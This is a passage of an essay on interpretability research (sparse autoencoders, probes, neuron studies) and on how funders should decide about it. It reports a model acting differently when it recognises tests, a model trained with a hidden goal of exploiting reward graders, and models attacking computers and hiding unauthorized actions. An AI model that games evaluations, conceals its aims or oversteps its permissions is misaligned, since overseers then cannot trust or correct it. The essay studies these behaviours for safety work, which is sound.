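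These scores made steady progress possible. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced a design that needed about half as many active features for the same accuracy. They then asked people to rate how interpretable features from the old and new designs were, without knowing which was which. The new features' ratings averaged 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could be due to chance. A large improvement in the scores had made the features little or no easier to understand. Templeton and colleagues found that one change to the penalty improved the scores but made the features harder to interpret.

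A sparse autoencoder can score well on both sparsity and reconstruction without explaining anything. If it had a separate feature for every set of activations it would ever receive, only one feature would be active at a time and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the autoencoder would just be a list of those activations.

Bricken and colleagues had looked for a satisfactory measure of feature quality and not found one, and Lieberum and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on a reliable one. Even a perfect measure of how understandable features are would not have settled whether they were useful for safety. Catching a deceptive model requires knowing how often a deception feature is inactive while the model is deceiving. Templeton and colleagues could show that when a feature was strongly active, its concept was usually present, but they had much more trouble measuring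 whether the feature was active whenever the concept was present.

The two numbers also did not measure how SAEs compared with simpler tools such as linear probes, which are classifiers trained on activations to detect one chosen property. Templeton and colleagues made a few comparisons with probes, and their SAE features usually worked better for steering. But they had built each probe from only the handful of examples they used to pick out the feature, and a probe normally learns from many more. They left open whether the advantage would matter in practice.

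In Laudan's terms, there was a good case in 2024 for pursuing SAEs, which had gone from a toy model to a commercial one in eight months. There was much less reason to accept that they could find a hidden aim. A funder could have paid for an inexpensive direct test, since Gemma Scope was free and probes take little compute to train. The test would have involved training a probe on a few thousand true and false statements, then checking whether any SAE feature classified the remaining statements more accurately than the probe. Several teams ran such tests in 2025.

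## Interpretability since 2025: failed tests, new priorities and a disputed revival

Google DeepMind had released hundreds of SAEs for other researchers to use, and its own team ran one of the first direct tests of their value. The team reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with a task as hard as detecting deception, they should already do better than existing methods on some practical task. It tested them on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

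### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

The obvious tool for this job is a linear probe trained on a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. A probe has thousands of weights, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data, such as a phrase that is common in the harmful examples. A classifier that uses only a few SAE features is less able to learn such patterns, so Smith and colleagues expected it to do better on requests unlike those in its training data.

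They trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 requests to a Gemma 2 model and tested them on 3,850 from different collections. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, pieces of text meant to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and two others only in the test. The researchers also wrote harmless requests that looked harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous question contained. The test included new types of these as well, such as requests to repeat the question in capitals.

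The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier with a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on new requests of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected it to do better. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the activations themselves, so the SAE was probably discarding information the probe needed.

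The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which made the test slightly unfair to SAEs, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets.

The result has at least two explanations. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe succeeds by mixing many concepts, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. Which explanation is right matters little to someone who wants to catch harmful requests. Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups were getting similar results.

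### More tests against simple methods

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared classifiers on 113 datasets under conditions where SAEs might have an advantage: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE classifiers won on some datasets, but any method will if it is tried on enough of them. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAEs to a set of ordinary methods improved results when the method was chosen by validation score, and they found no consistent gain.

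*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared methods for steering Gemma 2 models to work a given concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept was there, whether the answer followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which one low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5, for example, give 1.0 instead of 1.5. This matters because strong steering often makes a model babble. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, and SAE features scored less than 0.2. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues made SAE steering two to three times better by choosing features for their effect on the output instead of for the texts that activate them, so part of the low SAE score in *AxBench*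 was due to how people picked features.

None of these tests could check whether an SAE had found the right features, because nobody knows what a language model's true features are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by building artificial activations from features they had chosen. SAEs trained on these activations accounted for 71% of the variation in them but recovered only 9% of the features. This can happen because many different sets of directions can add up to nearly the same activations. The researchers also compared fully trained SAEs on real language models with SAEs that had some of their values left random. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90.

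The 9% was measured on artificial activations, and those of Claude or Gemma may be easier or harder to take apart. The comparison with random values is more worrying, since interpretability scores were a large part of the case for SAEs in 2023 and 2024. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point to the same weakness across the field in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard statistics of the time, found brain activity that seemed to respond. SAEs, probes and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Passing checks against random values or random networks is therefore stronger evidence for a method than convincing examples are.

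### What sparse autoencoders were good for

A linear probe needs labeled examples of what it is meant to detect, so it can't find something nobody has thought of. SAEs don't need labeled examples, and most of their successes have come from searches in which researchers didn't know in advance what they were looking for.

One study found features in Gemma 2 that were active for familiar names of people, films or cities, and others that were active for unfamiliar ones. Amplifying the features for unfamiliar names made the model decline questions it could answer. Amplifying those for familiar names made it invent facts about people who did not exist. In another study, Anthropic used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. The model had to write a second line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" were active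 before it had written any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. The early activity surprised them because the model produces text one word at a time, and they had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. More recently, Anthropic has described a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts absent from its output.

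A blind audit came closest to testing the original hope. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the automatic graders used to train chatbots. The training included invented documents saying that graders prefer recipes with chocolate. Four teams who did not know the goal then had three days to find it. Three succeeded, using SAEs and other methods. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

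The three successful teams could also search the training data, which included the documents about graders. The audit therefore showed that auditors with full access can find a hidden goal, but it did not show how much the SAEs contributed. It also involved only one model and four teams.

### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped seeking a nearly complete explanation of how a network works. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It would measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. It would try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written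 reasoning, and develop new ones only if those failed.

The team admitted that it had spent much of 2024 making SAEs more accurate for a given number of active features, but could not say how reducing the error affected what an SAE could do. Half a year after Anthropic's first results, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. It learned more from the tests on practical tasks, and concluded that SAEs are a powerful way to find unexpected things, but that someone who knows what to look for should collect examples and train a probe.

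Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers ran the model on two contrasting prompts and took the difference between the resulting activations as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted this direction during the tests, misbehavior rose to about 8%.

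The model's true rate of misbehavior is probably not 8%. The subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. The subtraction may also have disturbed the model in other ways and caused some of the misbehavior, and Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty. Even so, Anthropic showed that 0% was too low, which mattered for a model about to be released, and did so without understanding most of what was happening inside the model. SAEs, after years of work, did no better than the direction from a single pair of prompts.

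This case also shows how much a method's ranking depends on the task. *AxBench* had ranked simple steering directions far below prompting. But prompting is a poor way to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, because an instruction to ignore the possibility draws attention to it. A laboratory that had relied on *AxBench* alone might have dropped steering, which worked on Sonnet 4.5.

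The Google DeepMind team had other reasons to doubt that anyone would soon explain a whole network. SAEs still reconstructed activations with substantial errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts sometimes take over its work, so an important part can look useless. Models also now act over many steps, using tools and reading the results, and studying the activations for a single word doesn't capture that added complexity. Timing mattered too, because the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives special weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five.

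The DeepMind team could not rule out that the larger project would succeed with more time and money, and it said that others need not stop. It kept SAEs for exploration and continued to study model internals with probes and steering. But it asked that ambitious work be judged like all other work, by results on tasks instead of reconstruction error. In Laudan's terms, DeepMind stopped pursuing complete explanations without deciding whether they were possible.

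### Anthropic follows a year later

Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote SAEs, and its team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into understandable components. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

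The first reasons in the update have more to do with new needs than with disappointing results. Companies check their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering, and this check is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, monitors that read activations directly become more valuable.

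Claude and other models had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" during these incidents, and Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability. A third reason is that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts, and the team wants to be able to predict this.

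Anthropic kept a good deal of basic research, including work on how models think and how their training generalizes. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, were still trying to read a network "the way we read a computer program". They studied connections that arise only because features have to share limited space, and that do nothing useful or even do harm. Separating these from the connections that matter is one step toward a complete explanation, and in 2026 Anthropic was still working on it in a model with a single layer.

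### The case for full explanations

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. He compared the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a debugger that shows every step. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behavior, such as that a model is honest or that it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. Gao also expects an understanding of mechanisms to carry over to future models better than a technique that happens to work on a current one.

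His group had just published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which described a new way to get such mechanisms. The researchers trained small language models in which nearly all weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, instead of untangling an ordinary network. They then removed everything a model didn't need for some simple task, such as closing a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For this task, a few units were enough to detect the opening mark and copy it to the end. On a set of tasks like this, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

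The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Google DeepMind saw no sign that such methods would become efficient enough for the largest models. Closing quotation marks is also a much simpler behavior than deception. But circuit size at a given level of performance is a better measure of progress than the older scores for SAEs, because a small circuit that still does the task leaves less of the behavior unexplained.

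A common objection to proxy tasks is that they reward whatever beats a baseline, whether or not anyone understands the result. A probe that catches harmful requests may rely on something its designers would never guess, and it may stop working when users change their wording. DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly tells itself to lie. It would score very well on a benchmark made of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team responds that some proxy tasks do require understanding, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving someone.

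That answer is reasonable, but it works only for goals that researchers can turn into a task today. DARPA's shared tests served speech recognition well because the error rate measured very nearly what users wanted. No existing test measures as closely whether a method would catch a deceptive model more capable than any now in use. Tests can also reject a young program too early. Hinton's group in Canada would have failed a test on the vision benchmarks of 2008, four years before it won the ImageNet contest. SAEs had more researchers and money than that group, so it was fair to expect results from them sooner. Sparse models are newer, and their supporters can more reasonably ask for time.

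### Were the neurons readable all along?

Both companies had assumed that a network's neurons were too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah at OpenAI, had believed this too. In October 2026 he published an essay for Goodfire, an interpretability startup, arguing that much of the evidence for this belief had been misread.

One example was the InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share. If so, the neuron has one meaning, and the researchers who gave it several described it at the wrong level. He rejects the car-and-dog circuit that first suggested superposition because no later neuron reads that combination back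 out. As far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit like it.

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with newer techniques that help deep networks learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but he finds 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks overlap unrelated features when they run short of neurons, as superposition holds, neurons in the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated features the most. Instead, they had broader meanings, such as one neuron for all cars, where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. This is the best evidence in the essay because superposition and his own account predict different results.

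The essay then discusses modern language models, in which a neuron can output a negative number as well as a positive one. The two signs often mean different things, so Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. From preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand 2% to 4% of poles.

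These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated topics do so because their meaning spreads as they learn. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. The explanation is plausible, but it could be used to explain away nearly any mixture, since most pairs of topics are linked by some chain of associations. To test it, a researcher would have to show that the chain formed during training, as Cammarata did for this neuron.

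### Replies, and who gains

The essay spread quickly. One researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, and another called it a major moment in scientific history. Others were unimpressed, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports three of their responses secondhand. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who helped write the team's December 2025 post, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

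Potts's description is too harsh for the retrained vision models, which other people can inspect, and fairer for the preliminary figures on Qwen3-32B. Hilton's number can't be checked without an agreed way to count what people understand, but his underlying point is good. A list of neurons with their meanings doesn't explain what the model does with them, just as knowing the meaning of every word in a contract doesn't tell a reader what the contract commits anyone to. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

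Goodfire sells interpretability products, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has talked with it about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore gains financially if people believe that models are easier to understand than they had thought, which is a reason to give more weight to tests by people outside the company.

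### How clean the neurons are

The first detailed evidence from language models came from Goodfire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Their model was a mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each word or piece of a word to a few groups of neurons, the experts. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

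inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study by pseudonymous researchers, used the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each piece of a word. Four families of models showed the trend with size:

| Model family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
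| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number kept rising. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% left out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. The study did not test whether each neuron has one meaning. But its results weaken any hope that understanding single neurons would make large models easy to follow, since explaining one step of the largest Gemma 3 model would mean considering 286,000 neurons.

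Other results favor neurons. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, had shown a year before that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many features found by transcoders are really single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it made "John" more likely as the next word. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less.

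That 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A neuron can have several meanings across all texts but only one at a time. That is enough for following a model's reasoning on a particular occasion, but not for ruling out deception on every occasion, because the rare meaning might be the dangerous one.

Some neurons do look mixed. *DUNE* (2026) describes two in the smallest Gemma 3 model, which is about a hundredth the size of Qwen3-32B. One responds to the styling of web pages and to conversation, and the other to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Small groups of neurons also explain only part of what larger models do. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama 3.1 for groups of at most 128 neurons that were necessary and sufficient for a prediction, within at least one layer. It found them for 10.3% of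 new prompts, with tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic.

Superposition may also have survived in another part of the network. Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where the need for space is much greater, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, Cammarata is right about neurons, Elhage and colleagues were right about superposition, and the research community applied the hypothesis to the wrong part of the network.

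### Which results would decide the matter

The claim about neurons needs a blind test on several models. One group would describe a mix of randomly chosen neurons, SAE features and random directions, and another would use the descriptions to predict activations on new text, including weak activations. If neurons did little better than random directions, as SAEs did in some of Korznikov's tests, the case for the revival would be much weaker. Tigges and colleagues used random directions for comparison in part of their study, and inneratom-ai plans a labeling study of the 90% claim. A stricter test would replace the neurons' real activations with the predicted ones and measure how much worse the model performed. That would test whether the descriptions together explain the model, which is closer to Hilton's objection.

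The hidden-goal audit is the best starting point for resolving the larger dispute, but it needs more models and better controls. Researchers could train perhaps twenty models, half of them with hidden goals, and randomly assign teams to different tools: conversation only, probes and steering, SAEs, or neurons. Every team would have the same amount of time and no access to the training data, and would be penalized for false alarms. If the teams with SAEs or neurons found goals that the others missed, those methods would meet DeepMind's standard for success. If those teams did no better over several rounds with improving tools, large further investment in their methods for this purpose would be hard to justify.

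Gao's program has a simpler measure, which is how much more computing a sparse model needs than an ordinary one. If sparse models needed about ten times as much instead of several hundred, and their circuits still explained more than toy tasks, that would answer DeepMind's main objection to the program.

The pragmatic approach also depends on methods that work on today's models continuing to work on their successors. Anthropic could test this by using the method it applied to Sonnet 4.5 to suppress each new Claude model's awareness of being tested. If researchers included a model trained to misbehave only outside tests, they would know what the method should reveal. If it kept revealing the hidden misbehavior as models grew more capable, partial understanding would be enough for at least one important task. If it began to fail without warning, Gao's argument for understanding the mechanism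 would be much stronger.

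## How funders can decide whether to cut, keep or expand interpretability research

The organizations that could pay for audits and blind tests like these want different things from interpretability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ their own teams, partly to check models they are about to release, and do not usually publish what those teams cost. Philanthropies, governments and investors pay for much of the other work.

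### Who pays, and what they ask for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, has these estimates for the largest funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
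| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

These sums cover all AI safety work, not just interpretability, and many are best guesses. The compiler estimated Longview's 2026 figure by doubling the growth in its total over the first half of the year. Even if the 2026 total for all these funders turns out a third lower than estimated, they will have more than twice as much to give as in 2025. They can expand one approach without cutting another if they can find enough good researchers.

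Coefficient's staff assess possible grants by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how much further work would help), according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from MATS, a training program for safety researchers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project with money from several governments, companies and foundations. The first round had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, which it judged on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. AISI planned another round for summer 2026 but later announced on the program's page, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar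 program that year.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects that develop new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behavior in AI models. The offer appeared in its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

Eric Schmidt also invested in Goodfire, which raised $150 million in early 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* records that Anthropic had joined an earlier $50 million round. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire describes a platform for training, debugging and monitoring models, and reports using interpretability to halve the rate at which a language model invented facts. Goodfire also pays for basic research. But its investors need it to have paying customers, and customers can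 notice that a model invents fewer facts much more easily than they can notice that it has no hidden aim.

All these criteria are for choosing new projects, and none specifies a result that would end a program. Coefficient did divide one grant into stages. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the nonprofit, which works on both the theory of alignment and experiments, will get $108 million and then up to $52 million more, depending on its hiring and its need for computing. Those conditions protect Coefficient from paying for researchers Resolution cannot find, but they do not depend on whether the research works.

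### How to divide researchers between programs

*Reverse engineering*, part of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's survey of the field, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on the ambitious project of breaking networks into parts and explaining how the parts interact. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), from the same survey, estimates that 30 to 60 do pragmatic work. At the midpoints of these ranges, about three researchers do ambitious work for every one who does pragmatic work.

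At least one researcher is in both groups, and the balance between them has probably shifted since Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed direction. A funder who wants to correct the 2025 imbalance should first find out how much of it remains.

The ratio also doesn't show which program has too many people. That depends on what the next researcher would add to each, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten researchers can work on either of two programs. With all ten, the leading program has a 50% chance of success. If two of them move to its rival, the leader's chance falls only to 48%, because the last few people were adding little, and the rival gets a 15% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one program succeeds is

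1 − 0.52 × 0.85 = 56%

If every researcher joined the program most likely to succeed, the community's chance of success would be 50%. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can help. If the members of a successful program share the credit equally, each of the eight researchers on the leading program can expect 6% of it (48% divided by eight), and each of the two on the other program can expect 7.5%. Someone who mainly wants credit then has a reason to work on the less promising program. A funder can get the same effect by reserving money for that program.

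Moving people between work on probes and work on complete explanations helps less when both programs would fail for the same reason. For example, both would fail if future models' aims were hidden in a form that nobody could read from their activations. Some of the money should therefore go to alignment research that does not depend on reading activations.

### When bad news travels too fast

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how a research community can abandon a good idea by accident. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he simulated scientists choosing between an established method and a new one that is better. In each round, every scientist tries whichever method looks better so far, then learns from their own results and those of colleagues. If early results for the new method happen to be bad, everyone may drop it, and then nobody produces the evidence that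 could correct the mistake.

In Zollman's simulations, communities of scientists were more likely to settle on the better method when each scientist received results from only a few others, although they took longer. An unlucky result then reached fewer people, so somebody kept trying the better method. One of his examples was research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

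*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) tested this result and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard to learn about, meaning that there are few scientists, their experiments are small, and the two methods are nearly equally good. Otherwise it mostly slows the community down.

The size of the experiment matters because a better method can look worse by chance in a small trial. Suppose the old method works in half of all cases and the new one in 60%. The chance that the new method succeeds in fewer than half the cases is 17% in a trial of 10 and under 2% in a trial of 100.

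For interpretability, this makes larger tests a better remedy than keeping groups apart. The negative results on SAEs in 2025 came from several teams and many datasets, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The hidden-goal audit was much smaller, so funders have more reason to worry that chance made its result too favorable or too unfavorable.

### What a test is worth

Larger tests cost more, so a funder needs a way to judge whether one is worth the money. If a program has a 20% chance of success, would be worth $100 million if it succeeded, and needs another $15 million, the expected value of continuing is 0.2 × $100 million − $15 million, or $5 million. Money already spent doesn't affect this calculation, because stopping won't recover it.

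Now suppose a test costs 2. Of programs that would eventually succeed, 80% pass it, and so do 20% of those that would fail. The funder might also look at a weak metric, which 60% of the eventual successes and 50% of the failures pass:

| Result | How often | Chance of success afterward | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 32% | 50% | 35 |
| Fails the test | 68% | 6% | −9 |
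| Passes on the weak metric | 52% | 23% | 8 |
| Fails on the weak metric | 48% | 17% | 2 |

With the test, the funder continues after a pass and stops after a fail. This plan is worth 0.32 × 35 − 2, or 9.2, compared with 5 for continuing without a test. The test would be worth buying at any price up to 6.2.

The weak metric is worth nothing, even if it is free, because continuing is the better choice whatever the result. It could matter if the decision were closer. If the remaining cost were 18 instead of 15, stopping would be better after a fail, and the metric would be worth about 0.6.

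The older scores for SAEs look like weak metrics. A well-controlled search for hidden goals would probably be closer to the test that costs 2, since a method that could never reveal deception should be unlikely to pass.

Nobody knows the real numbers for interpretability, and the payoff is the least certain. But funders don't need to know the exact chance of success to make this decision. With the costs and pass rates above, paying for the test is the best choice for any starting chance between about 7% and 34%. A skeptic who puts the program's chance at 10% and an enthusiast who puts it at 30% should both run the test, although if no test were available, the skeptic would stop the program and the enthusiast would continue it.

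### Keeping a few people after a cut

A program that fails the test has about a 6% chance of success, and the funder should stop paying for it at full scale. That chance may rise later, as neural networks came back when computers and data improved. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a new idea or cheaper computing later raises this program's chance of success to 40%. Restarting it would then be worth 40 − 15, or 25, so the possibility of restarting it is worth a quarter of that, or 6.25, now.

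If everyone has left in the meantime, the funder has to find and train new people. If this adds 10 to the cost, the restart is worth 15 instead of 25, and the possibility of it is worth 3.75 instead of 6.25. A small team that keeps the skills and software in working order prevents that loss, so it is worth 2.5. The funder should keep the team if it costs less than 2.5 over the whole wait. If there would be no time to rebuild a team, the small team is worth the full 6.25.

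Small grants have kept interpretability researchers going before. Manifund, a platform that lets part-time grantmakers give away money, describes several cases in *Regranting in 2026*. In 2023 it gave Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, $25,000, which paid for six months of work. He used the money to release a popular software library for SAEs and worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, among other projects. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring what models have learned, got its first funding, $2,500, from the same program.

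Manifund was raising money when it published these stories, and it chose them because they turned out well. It also values a $143,000 grant to Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution, by how much money the group later raised. That fundraising shows that other funders were impressed, which is weaker evidence than a research result. Still, Bloom's grant was so small that a funder could afford many failed grants for one success like it.

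### Ending projects and keeping people

Evidence from other fields suggests that patient funding gets better results, at least from good researchers. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared American biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who had grants from the National Institutes of Health. The Howard Hughes institute pays scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure, while the National Institutes of Health grants are shorter and tied to a planned project.

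The Hughes scientists published highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also published more papers that attracted little attention, as expected of people who take more risks. Tolerance of failure may not explain all of the difference, because Hughes also chose its scientists carefully and supported them generously.

The US government's agency for advanced energy research, ARPA-E, is stricter. Its program directors check projects against milestones, and they can change the milestones, adjust the budget or end a project early. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied the agency's internal records in *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020) and found that directors used these powers, including to end projects that were doing badly. The records cannot show how many of those projects would have recovered if funding had continued.

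A funder can tolerate failure by people, as Hughes does, and still end projects, as ARPA-E does, by cutting a line of work while continuing to pay the people who did it. Google DeepMind did roughly this with SAEs. Its team can still use what it learned about them if a better version appears, and researchers whose jobs are safe have less reason to hide bad results.

### How well people judge proposals

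Tests can replace some of the opinion about a program's chances, but someone still has to decide which proposals to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much safety researchers agree on which proposals are worth testing. A Claude model wrote 135 research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. They had about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion.

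The first scores barely predicted which proposals other researchers would prefer. Given two proposals, researchers favored the same one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgments made with strong confidence. This agreement was between researchers from different pairs, so the rise was not just due to partners persuading each other. Agreement on less confident judgments stayed close to chance.

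The finished benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues put agreement at 83% by a more common measure, which covers only 50 of the pairs. Claude Fable 5, the best of the AI models they tested, matched the original choices 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance.

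A funder who relies on one reviewer's quick opinion is therefore using something like the weak metric above. Asking reviewers to discuss proposals and state their confidence takes little effort and seems to help, though a longer reading might help more. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Machine learning researchers in 2000 might well have agreed that neural networks were a poor choice, and a benchmark built from their preferences would have given models higher scores for repeating that mistake. Funders could test reviewers' judgment better by recording their predictions, funding some of the proposals they disliked, and comparing the results a few years later.

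### What is different about alignment

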